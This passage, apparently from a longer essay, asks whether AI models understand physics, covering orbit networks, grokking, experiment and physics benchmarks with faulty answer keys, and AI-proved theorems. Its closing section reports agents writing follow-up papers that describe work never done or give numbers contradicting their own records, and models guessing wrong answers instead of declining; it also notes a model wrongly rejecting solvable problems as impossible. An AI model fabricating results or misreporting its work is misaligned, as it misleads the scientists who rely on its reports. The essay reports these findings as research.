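Most of the models' predictions over five solar systems were poor, although all three models could certainly have stated the law. This looks like the failure of Feynman's polaroid class, because the models did not connect a law they could state with numbers that were a case of it. The comparison is limited, however, because writing out 450 numbers tests the ability to sustain a long output as well as physics, and someone who wasn't told what the numbers were could sensibly have drawn a smooth curve through the ten known values.

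### Whether a small network says anything about large ones

*Harvard and MIT Study*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, objects that the network trained on orbits was tiny. It had 109 million parameters, about ten thousand times fewer than the largest language models, and larger models sometimes have abilities that small ones lack. It was also trained only on coordinates, so nothing in its training required it to represent forces.

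In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the way the original network received positions probably mattered more than its size. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word rather than a number, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It never learned this well. Liu and colleagues found that making a network wider hardly improved its map of space, but using fewer bins improved it a great deal.

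The bins were also coarse. Each was about 0.014 of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, or some two million kilometres. The Sun's pull gives the Earth an acceleration of about 39.5 such distances per year squared, so in one week it bends the Earth's path away from a straight line by roughly

39.5 × (1/52)² ≈ 0.015

of that distance, which is the width of one bin. Rounding alone could hide the effect of gravity from one week to the next, and for the outer planets the effect is far smaller.

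Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added small random errors during training, which made the predictions more robust. The new network predicted orbits well, but not by Newton's method. When it was given 100 earlier positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly from its internal state, but could read the force only roughly. The network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done before Newton explained why orbits are elliptical.

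They then let a network see only the last two positions. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and a network with no long curve to continue has to get the acceleration from somewhere. In this network the force was almost perfectly readable and the ellipse only roughly. But the network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, because one inaccurate position matters less among a hundred than among two. The Mayan astronomer would have preferred it, and on accuracy he would have been right.

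This explains much of the original failure but doesn't reverse it. All the planets in Liu and colleagues' data orbited suns of the same mass, whereas the suns' masses in the original study differed by a factor of up to ten, and two positions are not enough to work out a sun's mass. Being able to read the force from the network is also less impressive than it sounds. By the formula above, the acceleration is nearly a fixed combination of three successive positions, so it is to be expected in a network that holds the last two and predicts the third. The researchers also had to know about force before they could look for it. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network did recover the law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

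Training a network to predict orbits therefore doesn't by itself lead it to Newton's law, because it can predict just as well or better without the law. But Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a frontier model whose task was to find a general rule did find one. Physicists had worked out formulas by hand for collisions of small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these formulas, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, which another version of the model proved. The model was working from exact expressions, which are easier to generalise from than rounded coordinates.

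### A network that stopped memorising

A small network can also find a general method when doing so improves its predictions. The best-understood example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 the way a clock adds hours, starting again from 0 after 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network was trained on the answers to 30 per cent of them.

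It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised them. The researchers kept training it on the same sums, and after around 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

To find out what had changed, Nanda and colleagues examined the network's internal numbers and found that it was adding by rotation. An ordinary clock with 12 hours is enough to show the method. Each hour is an angle of 30 degrees, so to add 9 and 5 one turns by 270 degrees and then by 150. This makes 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with the rules from school trigonometry:

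cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° cos 150° − sin 270° sin 150° = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = sin 270° cos 150° + cos 270° sin 150° ≈ 0.87

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = 0.5 cos(30°c) + 0.87 sin(30°c) ≈ cos(60° − 30°c)

The correct answer, 2, scores 1. The neighbouring hours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

On a single clock face with 113 numbers, the right answer would score 1 and the numbers beside it 0.998, which is too close to separate them reliably. The network therefore used five clocks at once, on which each step of 1 turns the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 360/113 degrees. The right answer scores 1 on all five. If the clocks count equally, its total is 5, while the next number's total is about −2.

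The researchers confirmed this by removing parts of the network's calculation. The network did no better than guessing when they removed the five clocks, and slightly better than before when they kept only the clocks. They also found that the clocks had been forming gradually, well before accuracy on new sums jumped. The training method included a penalty on large internal numbers, and the jump came when this penalty cleared away the memorised answers. So for some time the network had contained a general method that an examiner could not have detected from its test scores.

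*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as one from "rote memorization to principled understanding". "Rote memorization" is accurate, but whether the network reaches "principled understanding" depends on how much one requires of understanding. Success on new cases may not be enough, since the Mayan arithmetic also worked for eclipses that nobody had yet seen. This network can only add, and it has no way to recognise that finding the time four hours after ten o'clock is an example of the addition it does.

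Networks can also reach the same answers in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that other researchers changed the training settings and got a different mechanism, which they named the Pizza to distinguish it from the Clock. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules with no single method behind them. Perhaps this is because a language model has to fit arithmetic in among everything else it has learned. The small network had only one task, and a single method for it took fewer resources than memorising thousands of sums.

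### Choosing what to measure

In the lecture that mentions the Mayan astronomer, Feynman described how physicists look for a new law. They guess it, work out its consequences and compare them with experiment. If the consequences disagree with experiment, the guess is wrong. The Brazilian textbook with the invented rolling-ball figures left out the comparison with experiment. The orbit network could not make this comparison because it could not choose what to observe.

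*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can carry out experiments in mechanics. Unlike *NewtonBench*, it keeps the real laws, and the model must make a measurement or comparison. In each of 105 simulated scenes, the model has 26 tools for actions such as pushing an object, reading its speed, letting time pass, adding or removing objects, revealing hidden ones and submitting an answer. It gets 5, 10, 15 or 20 rounds, can use several tools in each, and fails if it hasn't answered by the end of the last one.

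In one type of scene, the model has to find out which of several spheres is hollow, which it can do by rolling them down a slope. A solid ball, like the one in the Brazilian textbook, has 5/7 of the acceleration of a frictionless block. A thin hollow ball has more of its mass far from the centre, so I = (2/3)mr² and the fraction is 3/5. By the time the solid ball has rolled 1 metre, the hollow one has rolled only 84 centimetres. Other scenes need a series of measurements. To find the coefficient of static friction between a block and a ramp, for instance, a model can gradually tilt the ramp until the block starts to slide, and take the tangent of that angle.

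The table gives the share of scenes that each model got right with the fewest and the most rounds.

| Model | 5 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K-2.5 | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4% | 50.5% |
| GLM-5 | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.7% | 27.6% |

Extra rounds helped Gemini and Kimi greatly and most of the others hardly at all. Part of the gain may come from having time to submit an answer. The models did better at identifying which object had some property than at calculating a number. They were especially bad at scenes with one physical concept and a long procedure, where GPT-5.5 scored 36.7 per cent and four of the seven models scored below 7 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Claude scored much higher, 66.7 and 71.7 per cent, on scenes that combined a long procedure with several concepts.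 Chan and colleagues concluded that the models' difficulty was more in carrying out experiments than in knowledge of physics.

They also measured how many of the numbers in a model's reasoning came from the simulator. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest share, about half, yet its average accuracy was close to the best. A model could evidently do fairly well by relying on what it already knew. In one scene, Qwen had to find the period of a pendulum 2 metres long. It failed to set the pendulum swinging, ran the simulator for a tenth of a second, saw nothing move and used the textbook formula:

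T = 2π√(2 / 9.81) ≈ 2.84 seconds

Chan and colleagues list this as a failure to experiment, although the answer was close enough to be correct. One could equally blame the question, since anyone who knows the pendulum's length can look up the answer.

DeepSeek R1 failed more clearly in a friction scene. It worked out the slope from the block's coordinates and, after using two of its five rounds, submitted the slope's tangent, 0.24, as the coefficient of friction. The tangent equals the coefficient only at the angle where the block begins to slide, and the model never changed the angle to find that point.

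Chan and colleagues published six examples of typical failures, including these two, and several of the others result from faults in the benchmark. One question asks which of two ropes has the higher tension. GLM-5 correctly chose the rope that held the heavier mass, but the answer key gave the number of the mass. Another asks how a platform's rotation changes when masses on it move inwards. GLM-5 answered that it speeds up by a factor of 1.05, but the key gave the number of an object. In a third, GPT-5.5 had to find the energy of a spinning disk whose mass was 2 kilograms in the question but 3.14 in the simulator. It used the simulator's value and was marked wrong.

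The scores are hard to interpret. The researchers regraded 150 answers that their automatic marking had wrongly rejected. Their category scores also don't match their overall scores. For DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen, the category scores, weighted by the number of scenes, average 13 to 16 points below the overall scores. Some categories have only five scenes, so one wrong answer key can shift that category's score by 20 points. The finding that "no model exceeded 67 per cent" is therefore a poor measure of how bad the models are at experimenting, though these problems don't show that they are good at it.

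In the strangest of the six examples, the question is which of two blocks of equal mass, one with low friction and one with high, travels further after the same push. Kimi pushed both and measured 0.1 metres for the low-friction block and 4 metres for the other. It noted that this contradicted the physics but went with its measurement. This counted as wrong because the correct answer in the key was the low-friction block. Chan and colleagues explain that they had set the friction values incorrectly in the simulator. Kimi could have looked harder for such a mistake, as Feynman said one must when an experiment disagrees with a law. But it had at least done the experiment, while the answer key, like the Brazilian textbook, gave the result expected from theory for a trial that would have come out differently.

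## What near-perfect scores and solved open problems show

Faulty answer keys can also make models look bad at ordinary physics. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, dropped the science benchmark GPQA Diamond from its overall index because the best models had little room left to improve on it. Physics seemed to be an exception. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 32.3 per cent on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, and 47.3 per cent on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which experts wrote to test AI systems. People who thought that models could recite physics but not use it could cite these scores.

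*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Yale University, reports that most of the failures it examined were not due to errors by the models. It covers six benchmarks. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics take most of their questions from existing exercises and exams, while experts wrote new questions for HLE-Physics, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics. Faculty members and graduate researchers decided whether each failure came from the model, the marking, or a fault in the question or its official answer. On the first three benchmarks, they attributed only 4 of 152 failures to the model.

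Some of the marking errors were elementary. In one problem, three identical balls sit on a smooth table with a rope tied round them and a fourth ball on top. Each ball has weight P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. The model answered P/(3√6) and the official answer was √6P/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. The marking program compared the form of the two expressions and gave the model zero.

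Other questions had faulty official answers. One asked how long an electron took to reach a detector, without giving a distance or a speed, and the official answer was 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the question didn't give enough information to tell, but GPT-4 had calculated an F1 score from inconsistent figures. In an HLE question about the angles between stars, the official answer for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) was −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so this ratio cannot be negative. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2, about 0.59, and the reviewer agreed.

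The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over several attempts, before and after the corrections.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
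| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

### How far to trust the corrected scores

On HLE-Physics and the three public-source benchmarks, the reviewers looked only at questions the model had failed. They could therefore find wrong official answers that had lowered the model's score, but not ones that had raised it. They also removed the faulty questions from these benchmarks, which automatically raised the score because the model had failed all of them.

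The effect is largest on HLE-Physics. A score of 47.3 per cent on 202 questions is equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers. The reviewers removed 86 questions that the model had failed, and

95.5 / 116 ≈ 82 per cent

so removing them could account for the entire rise to 78.7. That is fair if all 86 were really faulty, but some of the 104 questions the model passed may be faulty too. If 20 of them were, leaving those out as well would lower the corrected score to about 74 per cent. On PHYBench, by contrast, removing questions could have raised the score only to about 30 per cent, and most of the improvement came from marking correct answers as correct.

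Two reviewers independently judged 196 of the 250 failures on these four benchmarks and disagreed on 56. In 34 of those cases, they disagreed only about whether to blame the question or the marking. In the other 22, one of them blamed the model, and a third reviewer decided. The final count was 12 model errors. Even if all 22 disputes had gone against the model, it would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 failures. But the reviewers also saw an AI-written preliminary review, which may have influenced both members of a pair in the same direction.

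For CritPt the official answers are secret, so specialists worked out their own for 56 of the 70 challenges. Measured against these, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6 per cent before anybody had repaired a single question. If it had failed all 14 of the remaining challenges, its score would still have been

0.826 × 56 / 70 ≈ 66 per cent

or twice the published figure. It is harder to say what caused the difference. The official marking may have rejected correct answers, or some of the official answers may be wrong. The model could also use software tools in the Yale runs, as it could on HLE-Physics and CMT-Benchmark. Each challenge had only one reviewer, who was allowed to get help from AI, so the reviewer and the model could have made the same mistake. Anthropic had experts correct CritPt separately, and its own Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4 per cent on the result. A developer has an interest in a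 high score, but the two audits do agree that the published figures were far too low.

### The errors that remained

GPT-5.6-Sol still failed at least three of its four attempts on 45 of the 462 questions left after the corrections. Ansari and colleagues describe several of these failures, some of which look a lot like recitation.

One question involves three Feynman diagrams, the drawings that physicists use to organise calculations about particles. Each has a whole number called a symmetry factor, and the question asks for the sum of the three. The model correctly found 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but in all four attempts it answered with the sum of their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or about 0.09. It had apparently answered the usual question instead of this one, since physicists normally divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor and so usually need the reciprocals.

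In another case, the model applied a correct law where it didn't hold. When a shell bursts in the air, the centre of mass of its fragments continues along the original path. Textbooks use this to work out where one fragment lands from where the other does, but it works only if both land at the same time. Suppose a shell would have landed 100 metres away and bursts into two equal halves at the top of its path, 20 metres up and 50 metres out, while moving at 25 metres per second. The burst throws one half down and the other up at 15 metres per second. Taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared, the times t at which they land satisfy

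20 = 15t + 5t², so t = 1 second

20 = −15t + 5t², so t = 4 seconds

and the halves come down at 75 and 150 metres. The point midway between them is at 112.5 metres, not 100, because the first half has been lying on the ground while the second was still flying. GPT-5.6-Sol overlooked this problem in every attempt. Leading models made a similar mistake when they fell back on textbook energy relations in Zhang's invented world where everything fades.

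### Problems that nobody had published

The HLE questions had been public for some time, so contamination could have helped the model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by asking physicists for 50 research problems whose solutions had never appeared anywhere. A leading expert in the right speciality could solve a typical one in about a day. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next main model, solved 49 with web access, at an average cost of about $2.30, and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way.

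One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. The solver has to find the original equations, change them for four dimensions, and write a program that handles the points where the equations break down. The problem took one of the physicists who did the original work about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved it correctly. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open Chinese model GLM-5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake you would expect from someone who had only memorised them.

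The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the researchers at first gave GPT-6 Astra a lower score of nearly 90 per cent. They showed the model the human solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that in most cases the humans had made the mistake. The experts checked their solutions and found subtle errors, and once they had corrected these, their answers agreed with the model's. A student who only wanted to say what the examiner wanted to hear would hardly have done this.

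Chandra and colleagues also concluded that the models had memorised large parts of physics research. The models' scores hardly changed without the web, even though many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, and one uses notation that a human could not understand without looking up an earlier paper. Feynman's students had also memorised a lot, but the best models could adapt what they had memorised to a calculation nobody had published.

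These results have limits. Each model attempted each problem only once, and 49 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 89 per cent. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so the answers may have leaked. The researchers also describe the problems as "turn-the-crank", meaning that they need known techniques and no great originality.

### Two theorems from late 2026

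An open problem is a harder test of originality, because no one has a solution. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For the grid with a and b in its first row and c and d in its second, they are

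determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant and the permanent differ only in their signs, for larger grids too. For a grid with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products when written out in full. A shortcut taught in first-year mathematics computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. The best general method known for the permanent roughly doubles the work with every extra row. The theorem proves that no method made up of additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps for the permanent below any fixed power of the number of rows. It is an algebraic relative of the more famous P ≠ NP conjecture, which remains open.

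The other result, which OpenAI announced in late October, is about physics. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physicist's blog 4gravitons, explains that Yang–Mills theories describe every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists have used these theories successfully for decades, with shortcuts that mathematicians could not fully justify. A common shortcut replaces space and time with a grid of points. The results should approach definite values as the grid gets finer, but not every sequence of approximations does this. For example, 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... approaches 2, while 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ... grows without limit. OpenAI's AI proved that an exact theory exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) for the carriers of the strong nuclear force on their own. This is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, showing that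 the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

Both companies provided versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which every step is explicit enough for a computer to check. The computer can confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but somebody still has to check that the definitions mean what they should. For Yang–Mills theory, a committee of five experts took on this task. Its chair, David Gross, won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had written the problem's official description with Edward Witten.

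In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee members write that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first, the formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. This can happen because a theory of particles that never affect each other can satisfy all the general requirements for a quantum theory without being Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The members also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on.

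### From new results to understanding

The argument from these results is that the models cannot have been reciting, because nobody had a proof of either theorem for them to memorise. They must have drawn new consequences from what they had learned, which is a large part of grasping a theory's content. We would credit a person who did this in only one small field with understanding that field. OpenAI published several hundred further mathematical results in October, according to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), so the two theorems are not isolated successes.

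A sceptic can reply that a machine might find proofs by trying a vast number of possibilities and letting a checker pick out the one that works. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to show that the equations of fluid flow can break down, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. If 10,000 agents worked independently and each had only one chance in 2,000 of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of them would succeed is

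1 − (1 − 1/2000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

A solved problem therefore says little about how reliable a single attempt would be.

The search must have favoured steps that lead towards a proof, though. If a proof has 100 steps and there are 20 possible moves at each, there are about 10¹³⁰ sequences, far too many to try blindly, just as Block's list of every sensible conversation is far too long to write. A checker doesn't narrow the search enough, because it can only confirm that a step is valid. From x = y one can validly conclude that x + 1 = y + 1, then that x + 2 = y + 2, and so on for ever without getting closer to a proof. Some results also took much less searching. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that a chatbot settled an 80-year-old geometry problem about points a fixed distance apart after one straightforward query, and that mathematicians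 called its method "clever" and "elegant".

The sceptic's better reply is that the system learned which steps to favour from the proofs it was trained on and recombined them. The Yang–Mills proof drew on uncredited work, which fits this view and makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much of the proof was new. But mathematicians also learn from other people's proofs and recombine them, and a system may still have understood an idea that it found in somebody else's paper. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself at a meeting that Physics World covered, made the stronger claim that language models give "the consensus response" to hard questions, whereas the best physicists do not. The geometry result is a counterexample from mathematics, since the chatbot disproved a conjecture that had stood for 80 years.

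A more serious limit is that mathematical problems are already stated in the theory's terms. The examination candidate in Brazil could also work out the path of light through "material with a certain index", but he went wrong when asked about a piece of glass. Neither proof required the model to recognise anything in the world. In the Yang–Mills case, the committee had to make sure that the symbols described the right theory. That doesn't mean the AI had misunderstood it, since a proof can be correct even if its statement is weaker than it could be.

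### What physicists report

Physicists who use these systems describe a similar division. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas, who wrote one of the faulty solutions in *TheoPhysEval*, told Kagan-Kans that he runs AI agents almost around the clock. He now sends GPT-6 Astra one of his old papers each day, and it returns comments on nearly all of them. OpenAI gives him his subscription free. Juan Maldacena, an eminent theorist, uses AI to calculate and to search the literature, and said that it helps with calculations that used to be too long. Suvrat Raju, who co-ordinated *TheoPhysEval*, does not plan a second version because he thinks the first has reached the limit of well-defined calculations that people can do.

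Raju and his co-authors point out that before there is a well-defined calculation to do, somebody has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something to calculate. They stress that they speak only from their own experience, but they have found that AI agents choose uninteresting details when asked for new problems, and are poor at switching to a simpler problem when the first proves too hard. Ansari and colleagues took the kind of agent that had succeeded in mathematics and tried it on several open problems in theoretical physics, none of which it fully solved. One of the team, John Sous, wrote in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that such agents know an enormous amount but often seem unable to put it to practical use, and that they forget what they have already established and struggle to find the next worthwhile step.

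Part of the difference between physics and mathematics may lie in the problems. Physicists have no equivalent of Lean that an agent could use to check whether a new theory of gravity is true, and for many questions about quantum gravity they have no experiment either. An agent that was as good at physics as at mathematics might therefore still make slower progress in physics. Opinions about how useful AI is in physics also go out of date quickly. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Andrew Strominger of Harvard first got clever-sounding answers from ChatGPT that did not survive scrutiny. He later co-authored the paper on the gluon formula that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed.

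### Answering without knowing

Feynman wrote in his memoir that the students in Brazil would all "fake that they know". AI systems still do something similar, including in research. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at American national laboratories suggested directions for continuing their own published work, and nine leading agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

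Artificial Analysis measures a simpler form of this with a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The firm calls its measure the hallucination rate, though it is really a rate of guessing:

rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

In November 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could not give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59 per cent of the time. In late October, the firm had reported rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

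In the same test, GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A model can answer many questions correctly and still give wrong answers to a large share of the rest, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model answers 60 correctly and 24 wrongly and declines 16, while another answers 30 correctly and 3 wrongly and declines 67. The first model gives twice as many correct answers, but its rate of wrong answers among the remaining questions is 24/40 = 60 per cent, compared with 3/70 ≈ 4 per cent for the second. Of the answers each model gives, 71 per cent of the first model's are correct (60 out of 84), compared with 91 per cent of the second's (30 out of 33).

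Knowing a fact and knowing whether one knows it are separate abilities, and most examinations reward only the first. If a correct answer earns one mark and a wrong answer costs nothing, a student should always guess. If a wrong answer costs c marks, guessing pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses one mark, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is more than one half. Counting only correct answers removes that penalty, so developers who train or select models this way encourage guessing. The rate varies widely between models, which suggests that a high rate is avoidable with this technology.

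The rates are not directly comparable, because each covers only the questions that model could not answer, and for a knowledgeable model these may be mostly obscure. The test also covers isolated facts, so a model with a high rate can still be excellent at physics. In physics problems, a model can also be too ready to decline. Of the four *TheoPhysEval* problems that GPT-6 Astra missed without web access, it had wrongly rejected two as impossible to solve.
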